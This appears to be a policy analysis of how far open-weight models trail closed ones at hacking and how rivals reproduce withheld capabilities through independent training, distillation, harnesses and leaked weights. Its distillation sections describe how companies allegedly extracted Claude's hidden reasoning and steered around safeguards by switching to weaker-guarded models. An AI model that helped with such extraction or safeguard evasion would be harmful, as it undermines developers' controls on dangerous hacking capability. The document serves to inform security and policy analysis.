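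Practical tests give a better idea of what the scores mean. Programmers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and the fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. GLM-5.3 could already do this even if it was six months behind.

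UK AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks also implies a lag of at least 4.9 months, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The lag would be longer if an older closed model, such as Mythos Preview, could have done as well on the same networks. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while open-weight models have become much more capable.

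There is less evidence on DeepSeek's newer models. V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal exploit test, but that comparison included no closed model, so it doesn't show how far V4.1-Flash trails the closed models.

### Why the figures disagree

GLM-5.2 is the best example, because several groups tested it within weeks of its release.

| What the testers measured | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
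|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking, CAISI's combined tests | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Hacking, UK AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| General ability, CAISI's combined tests | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Hacking, UK AISI's cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

All five results can be true, because the measured gap depends on the subject tested. It also depends on the form of the test, since the two British hacking results are further apart than CAISI's results for hacking and general ability.

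Whether the gap is narrowing or widening also depends on the subject. The British institute found that the hacking gap narrowed between 2025 and July 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months at understanding photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

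Some of the apparent progress of open models may come from contamination, where test questions or answers get into a model's training data. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The model scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, close to Opus 4.6's 79%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, it scored 42% to Opus 4.6's 60%. This doesn't prove contamination, since the tests involve different work and developers may train models more on the kinds of task found in famous benchmarks. But the difference is a good reason to give more weight to tests that developers haven't seen.

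Closed models can also benefit from familiar tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a rebuilt test using flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data. The 100% is also not comparable with Kimi K3's 32.2%. *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, by the security vendor MindFort, explains that OpenAI's version had 20 flaws and required full control of the program, while the government testers used 41 and gave partial credit.

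Elicitation, the work of getting the best performance from a model, also affects the results. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%, enough to change its rank among models that all score above 90%. The British institute may have slightly overestimated how far open models lag, because it did little to tune them.

Token budgets also affect the measured gap. The British testers allowed 100 million tokens for each attack on the network, while CAISI set a limit of one million weighted tokens for its hacking puzzles. A small budget favours models that reach the answer quickly, and a large one favours models that can keep making progress. Equal token budgets also hide differences in price. If testers spent the same amount of money on each model instead, the cheaper open models could make more attempts and the gap might look smaller.

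Finally, a model's index score can change even if the model doesn't. On 23 October, Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December its score was 47. The most likely reason for the drop is that Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index between versions. A lag calculated from one model's October score and another's December score would be meaningless.

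### Released models and the true frontier

Almost all these estimates measure the lag from the closed model's release. Its developer had the ability earlier, because a finished model still needs testing and safeguards before release, though outsiders seldom know how much earlier. If a laboratory keeps a model private for two months and an open-weight rival matches it four months after release, the rival is six months behind the laboratory. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models.

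Open-weight developers also hold models back. Moonshot had K3.1 Pro on its servers before anyone could download it, and it also had a model slightly better at hacking that it never released. Release dates are therefore a poor measure of how far apart the companies' research is. Measuring that gap would require comparing the best private models on each side, although the date when the weights became public matters more for misuse.

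Restricted access kept the hacking ability of Mythos 5 from any criminal who couldn't get past Fable 5's safeguards. For that person, K3.1 Pro provided a new ability and may have been the best model available. The five-month lag measures how long Anthropic and its chosen partners had such an ability before the public did.

### How far the closed frontier has moved

OpenAI's newest models had gone well beyond Mythos 5 while K3.1 Pro was catching up with it. The UK institute tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts reviewed the network's security and planted no way in. "The Last Ones", by contrast, contains an intended path for the attacker to find.

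GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated equipment fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship as recently as July, failed every time. Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to last for some time.

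The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reasons for caution: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain the difference between the models.

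Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also shows uneven improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on short network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, up from 51%, and did not break into fully hardened targets. Zero Energy hardly tested Astra's ability to avoid detection, because nobody was looking for intruders.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that K3.1 Pro also attempted Zero Energy and failed. Nobody can calculate the exact open-weight lag for this range until a model with public weights completes it. GPT-6 Astra was available by 23 October, so the lag was at least 46 days and still growing when the institute published Kimi's result on 8 December.

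## How rivals reproduce a withheld capability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. About four months later Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues put in the same class as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. A rival can develop this ability through its own training, take hints from the first laboratory's announcements, train on the outputs of that laboratory's public models, or build better software around a weaker model. Keeping a model private hinders some of these methods much more than others.

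### Independent development

A rival may not need to train a model specifically for hacking to give it that ability, because writing an exploit is mostly ordinary programming. Developers can produce huge numbers of programming tasks for reinforcement learning because a computer can grade the results by running the code.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes hacking as an "emergent" ability that grew faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from post-training. It launched two months after GLM-5.2 and more than doubled the earlier model's results on exploitation tests. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments.

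The ability of Z.ai's model to find vulnerabilities was only partly emergent, since Axios reported that Z.ai also trained it specifically for this task by letting it practise in controlled environments. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence that such skills can be a by-product of other training, because the version trained without the security data kept about five-sixths of the model's gain over Kimi K3 at writing exploits.

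Chinese models' measured lag behind American ones in hacking is roughly four to seven months, shorter than the delay usually expected from China's more limited computing power. DeepSeek's founder put China's total computing power at 5% of America's, a twentyfold gap. Better training methods reduce the computing a given result requires, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models had been halving about every eight months. Closing a twentyfold gap takes 4.3 halvings (log₂ 20), so at that rate a Chinese developer would need almost three years to match an American model through efficiency alone.

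Much of the discrepancy probably comes from comparing countries' total computing power, when one training run uses only a fraction of it. That computing power also serves users and runs thousands of experiments, many of which fail, and a follower can skip some of the failures. Chinese developers may also have better hardware than US export controls are meant to allow. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which those controls cover.

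Withholding a model does not stop a rival from training its own. The rival needs chips, a good base model and tasks whose answers a computer can check, and it can get all of them without using the withheld model.

### Knowing that it can be done

A laboratory that keeps a model private usually still announces it, and the announcement is useful to competitors even if it reveals no method.

Suppose a rival is considering a $50 million training programme that would bring in $150 million if it worked. If its researchers put the chance of success at 20%, the expected return is $30 million and the company will spend its money elsewhere. Then another laboratory announces that it has achieved what the programme was meant to achieve. The researchers raise their estimate to 60%, the expected return becomes $90 million, and the programme goes ahead.

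When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users but published charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with longer thinking. Competitors now knew which approach worked. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights, 130 days later. OpenAI has complained since early 2025 about rivals training on its outputs, so DeepSeek may have had more information than the charts provided.

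System cards, the technical reports that laboratories publish with new models, name the tests on which a model did well, and those tests become targets for rivals. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3 by listing its scores on the cybersecurity tests CyberGym and ExploitBench next to those of American models. The Mythos announcement may have prompted Z.ai to work on hacking, and the timing fits, but a company selling a coding model had reasons to do so anyway.

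Announcing a software flaw can also help others find it with their own models. Anthropic's publicity for Mythos Preview included a flaw from 1998 in the operating system OpenBSD, so anyone testing another model knew which program to examine and roughly what kind of mistake to look for. Searching one file for a known bug is far easier than searching millions of lines of code for one that may not exist.

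A laboratory could close this route by saying nothing, but defenders can't prepare for an ability they haven't heard of. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations that used Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Laboratories also have commercial reasons to announce impressive results. As a compromise, a laboratory could publish the score and the warning but withhold the details of particular flaws until their fixes are in use.

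### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same if it can collect enough of the teacher's outputs.

The competitor first writes or collects prompts, often many thousands of variations on the kind of task it cares about. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. Then it discards the bad ones, for instance by running any code they contain, and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂, …, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce this quantity:

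L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives it 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the total, and if training raises the probability to 50%, it adds only 0.7. Over millions of replies, the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

Training a student model on a stronger teacher model's transcripts takes less compute than reinforcement learning for hard tasks. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts learns very little from the other 999. A single transcript of the teacher solving the task shows the student a full solution and corrects its prediction of every token. The most valuable transcripts include the teacher's reasoning, because the final answer alone doesn't show how the teacher reached it. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and training then reinforces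 the ones it grades highly.

The student model learns only from transcripts of the teacher's outputs. It does not receive the teacher's weights or the classifiers on the provider's servers, and a distiller can delete any refusals from the data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilling a frontier model helped a student towards dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the transcripts contained little about either subject. Anthropic thinks the student picks up general reasoning, which improves nearly everything it does. The company gave no figures for the size of this effect, although whether withholding works depends partly on it.

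### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

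Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sought to copy Claude's skill at coding and using tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished ones. Anthropic says it traced the requests through internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

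None of the three had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

The later figures are much larger. Anthropic's September report names seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors. The daily averages below are the reported totals divided by the number of days, assuming that "between May and July" means all three months.

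| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
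| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given | |

If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens. That would be less than 1% of the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3, but a very large amount for fine-tuning.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. The two companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts.

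The same report describes attempts by rivals to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's servers send users a coded reference instead of the raw reasoning, and a later request can use that reference to pick up where the model left off. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and prompted Claude to turn them back into text. Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests, found the few that worked and used those in a larger campaign.

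OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports a similar method, which operators used from early July to get the company's models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking the encryption or entering a database. OpenAI tied part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no hard evidence.

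Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Both accusers sell models that compete with the accused companies' cheaper ones, and Anthropic uses distillation as an argument for export controls it already favoured. But the accounts are detailed and describe the same method at two companies, and if the story about forwarding customers' private data were false, Moonshot could easily issue a specific denial. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but the counts don't show how much it contributed to any particular model.

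China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and said that distillation is a common, neutral practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The second statement defends distillation but leaves open whether the accused companies used it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, five days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of covert distillation aimed at Claude Fable 5, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

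Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the accusation implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusation reckless and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright point may matter in court, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot did what it was accused of.

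Xian's dates leave out Fable's first three days online in June, before Anthropic suspended it, but the model was still available for only about 19 days before K3's launch. That is far too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, though it could be enough for some late fine-tuning. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models for months. Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai. The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore much stronger than the evidence for Kratsios's specific claim about Fable 5.

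### Why K3 was weak at exploits

K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but fell far behind on writing exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain both results. Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so transcripts collected from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming and hardly any exploits. A model trained on them would learn to program but not to write exploits.

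Z.ai's behaviour offers some support. According to Anthropic, before launching GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers built hacking challenges from public vulnerability data and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai gave up and turned to another American laboratory's top model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Blocked requests therefore do leave gaps in a distiller's data, and at least one distiller thought the gaps mattered.

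Moonshot removed security data from K3.1 Pro's training, yet the model's score on the company's exploit test rose from 33.3% to 81.0% in about three months. That is harder to explain if K3 was weak because it had seen too few exploits. Moonshot could have distilled newer models in the meantime, but it attributes the progress mainly to reinforcement learning. Anthropic also found that hacking ability can transfer through unrelated transcripts, which counts against the idea that blocking a model's hacking outputs keeps rivals from copying the skill.

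A simpler explanation is that K3 had too little training on long tasks. Irregular, which tested the model separately, blamed unreliability over long operations more than missing security knowledge. Developing an exploit takes many steps and leaves little room for error, so a model that is slightly less reliable at each step can do much worse overall. Clark also suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to famous benchmarks, in which case K3 may have looked closer to the frontier on general tests than it was.

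If the refusals were responsible, K3 should be unusually weak in every field where Claude's safeguards apply, including advanced biology, and about as good as its general scores suggest in other fields. If poor reliability was responsible, K3 should fall behind on any sufficiently long task, including harmless ones. Nobody has published a comparison of K3's performance across these kinds of tasks. On present evidence, poor reliability is the more likely explanation, though the missing transcripts may have contributed modestly.

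### Better software around a weaker model

A harness can give a weaker model part of a stronger model's ability without changing the weaker model's weights. It breaks a large job into stages, starts a new attempt when one fails, and checks results before passing them on.

A harness can greatly raise a model's success rate without improving the model itself. In the earlier example of an attack with ten steps, a model that managed each step 60% of the time completed the whole attack 0.6% of the time. If a harness can tell whether a step worked and allows three tries at each, the same model's chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and its chance of passing all ten rises to about 52%.

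That calculation holds only if every step can be reliably checked and failed tries are independent and harmless. Searching source code for bugs on one's own computer comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because a program either crashes or doesn't and nobody notices the failures. Breaking into a live network doesn't meet them, since each failed try may raise an alarm. A harness also can't help with a step the model never gets right.

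Niels Provos, a security researcher, built a harness for finding software flaws on top of IronCurtain, his own open-source framework. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, he reports that the harness replicated the kind of discovery that had made Mythos Preview famous and found new flaws in widely used software. He ran it with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in April 2026. Provos concludes that the ability to find such flaws lies largely in the harness and not only in the newest models.

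Provos's new discoveries are stronger evidence for this than the replications, which had the benefit of Anthropic's publicity. But finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack, and Mythos Preview stood out for building complete exploits. Flaws also vary greatly in difficulty. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that the FreeBSD bug that the security company AISLE rediscovered was much simpler than the OpenBSD one. Provos is also demonstrating his own framework, so his results would be more convincing if other people reproduced them with it.

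The advantage of a good harness may also be shrinking. PentesterLab (2026) describes how Winfunc, which builds a system for finding vulnerabilities, is removing parts of its harness. Earlier models needed detailed instructions for tracing how an attacker's input reaches dangerous code, but current ones work out much of this themselves. The harness still assigns jobs, removes duplicates and checks findings. If this is typical, good harnesses help older models most, and each new open-weight model needs them less.

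Attackers use such software. Anthropic found that anyone can now download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that provide much of the tooling used in a suspected state-sponsored campaign the company described in November 2025. Using these frameworks doesn't require access to a withheld model. A laboratory could keep its own harness secret, but outsiders have shown that they can write good ones.

### People who move and weights that leak

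Researchers who change employers take with them a sense of which ideas worked and which wasted months. Wu Yonghui, for example, left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance. Such moves are lawful and ordinary, and refusing to sell a model does not affect them. Nobody can measure how much they speed up the new employer.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the withheld capability at once and in full. Two well-known leaks came through people who had permission to have the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the first Llama model's weights only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models in January 2024. Neither model was the most capable of its day, but both leaks show how badly restricted access works once outsiders hold the weights.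 Anthropic's partners, by contrast, use Mythos through Anthropic's servers and never receive the weights.

The United States prosecuted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Such information helps a rival build the systems needed to train its own model, which is slower than stealing one.

Keeping a model private gives its developer one less reason to move the weights off its premises, but it also makes them more attractive to thieves, who can't buy access to the same ability. Stolen access is a smaller risk than stolen weights. Distillers already use stolen API keys, and a vetted Mythos customer's key would let them use a model that isn't available to the public.

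### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model slows distillation more than it slows any other way of reproducing the model's capabilities. A competitor cannot collect transcripts from a model it cannot query, and Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Safeguards on a public model offer less complete protection, but they did defeat Z.ai's attempt to distill Fable. Account bans have been much less effective. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic soon resumed through a second pool. Anthropic has since made its models' hidden reasoning harder to extract and begun requiring proof of identity from suspicious accounts.

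Blocking a rival's fastest route to a capability delays the rival only by the difference between that route and the next fastest. Suppose a rival would need four months to match a withheld hacking ability by distilling the model that has it, and six months by its own training. Keeping the model private then delays the rival by two months, even if it prevents distillation completely. Nobody knows the real numbers, but GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea. Z.ai apparently had no transcripts from Mythos, yet it reached similar exploit-building skill in about four months.

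If Anthropic's account is right, Z.ai had some help from transcripts of public Claude models and of the other American laboratory's models. Anthropic argued in a June letter about Alibaba that distilling its public models helps China reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). To prevent that, a laboratory would have to guard the general reasoning and coding skills of every model it sells, which are what its customers pay for. Its competitors would have to do the same, because a distiller who meets strong safeguards at one company can go to another.

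## Two cases of withheld capabilities: hacking and code-breaking

Laboratories withheld language models long before any model could write an exploit. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and the training code and data because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released intermediate sizes in May and August. On 20 August OpenAI noted that several organisations could train a model as large as the full GPT-2 but that nobody had published one. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a model of that size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It still recommended staged release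 for later systems, along with early access for selected partners.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave partners early access on a much larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic described it as a general-purpose model whose hacking skills were so strong that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

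Roughly 50 organisations got access to the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

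Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing's 200 organisations were at best about one in a thousand of these defenders. Many others would benefit indirectly when a partner fixed software they used, but only once they installed the update.

Anthropic warned in its April announcement that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. Later reports give its forecast as either six to 12 months or six to 18 months, but the two ranges refer to different events.

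Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that in April Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar hacking skills within 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. By June, Anthropic therefore expected many companies to catch up sooner than the latest date it had given in April for one company.

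Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave a shorter timeline for open-weight models alone. He told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that defenders had "something like six months" before those models caught up at finding bugs.

### What was new about Mythos Preview

Stamos's forecast was about finding flaws, which is only part of what Anthropic withheld. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it.

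Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of 100 characters but accepts one of 120. The last 20 characters overwrite whatever the program had stored next to the name. Someone who notices that the program never checks the length has found a flaw. To exploit it, an attacker must also choose those 20 characters so that the program runs the attacker's code, and get past the protections that modern systems have against this.

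Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump in models' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, closed models would have reached the same level around November 2026.

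The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But the organisations were spending far more on looking for them, partly with credits from Anthropic. An older model run on the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But this was only one program, and it had been so heavily audited that there may have been little left to find.

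Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms can save a lot of work. If 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, a model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions produces about 510 warnings, about 500 of them false. At half an hour each, checking them takes about 255 hours. If the model wrongly flags only 0.1% of the sound functions, it produces about 20 warnings, which take about ten hours to check. A model that can write exploits can do much of this checking itself, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

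### Whether small open models had already matched it

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. If those models could do everything Mythos Preview did, Anthropic was withholding capabilities that anyone could already get by downloading an open model.

AISLE showed its models the relevant code. This tests whether a model understands a flaw it is shown, but not whether it can find the flaw in a whole program, where the flaw may depend on two pieces of code in different files that look harmless separately. A model that recognises a flaw in a short extract may also flag many sound extracts, and it would then produce hundreds of false warnings on a whole program.

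Vidoc, another security company, ran a test that was closer to a real search. It ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent, which let the models work through source files, and reported reproducing several of Anthropic's published findings. This is better evidence that older models could find such flaws. However, both models are closed, so the experiment does not show what small open models can do. Vidoc also knew from Anthropic's announcement which software was worth searching.

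Neither experiment shows a small open model turning a flaw into a complete attack, the task on which Epoch AI saw the large jump. AISLE's result does support the narrower conclusion that Anthropic's most striking examples of old bugs were weak evidence of a new ability. A company with many cheap models and a good system for dividing up the code could probably have found some of those bugs before April.

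### Closed rivals in the spring

OpenAI came close to matching the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, described the model as a step up over previous ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company, and did so in three of ten attempts. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the same attack in two of ten attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking puzzles.

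Those results made the two models look equal, but the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It published results for a newer version in mid-May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had solved before, in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing's partners had received the newer version in April.

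The difference between six successes and two could be luck. If two equally good models had eight successes between them in 20 runs, a particular one of them would have six or more about 8% of the time. But GPT-5.5 was also behind on newer exploit-building tests, where neither model was near the maximum score. Epoch AI placed GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about seven. OpenAI was therefore around four months of ordinary progress behind, although the margins of error overlap.

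Whether GPT-5.5 proved Anthropic's April forecast wrong depends on how strictly one defines "similar". GPT-5.5 was close enough to worry anyone who had counted on at least six months without a comparable rival. But the public did not get its full ability, because OpenAI kept the more permissive versions for vetted defenders.

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos announcement. A week earlier, it had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Either the company made the last improvements very quickly, or it accepted less protection than its statement implied was necessary.

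Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the restricted version, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the public version, performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8, because its safeguards passed hacking requests to that model. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers who didn't defeat the safeguards therefore still had access to much weaker hacking capabilities than Glasswing's partners had been using since April.

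### Open-weight models from June to December

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model to attract headlines for matching Mythos. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* on 1 July that tests by the security company Semgrep found the two models in roughly the same range at targeted vulnerability detection. Open-weight models had taken about ten weeks to catch up on this narrow skill, compared with the six months Stamos had estimated. But GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through "The Last Ones".

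Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and completed that attack once in ten attempts. It was much weaker at exploits and completed none on ExploitBench, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models may be exaggerated.

GLM-5.3 was a much more serious rival. Z.ai launched it in August with early access for selected security partners and published the weights around the end of the month. Axios reported that the company claimed a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models must reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview had scored 83%, according to *Section 3*, a copy of the cybersecurity chapter from its system card. Epoch AI thinks the strongest models are near the limit of what CyberGym can measure and that its instructions are unclear, so the close scores are weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

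Anthropic's comparison is more informative because it required working exploits. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 built 50 and Mythos Preview built 56, according to the Donweb blog article *GLM-5.3*. Two models with the same true success rate would differ by at least six exploits about half the time. Although Anthropic competes with Z.ai, it was conceding that a free Chinese model had caught up with its most celebrated one. Fasano and colleagues add that US government testers at CAISI separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

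In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the British institute found comparable to Mythos 5 on three newer simulated networks. The comparison did not include the older Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than that model, so K3.1 Pro had presumably reached Mythos Preview's level on such tasks too.

| Test | Anthropic's model | Open-weight model | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
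| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | Mythos Preview, 83% | GLM-5.3, 84.5% | Yes, but the test is nearly exhausted |
| Building working exploits | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 | GLM-5.3, 50 of 410 | Yes, within the margin of chance |
| "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | Not by K3 |
| Small company network with antivirus software | Mythos 5, 2 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 of 10 | Yes, on very few attempts |

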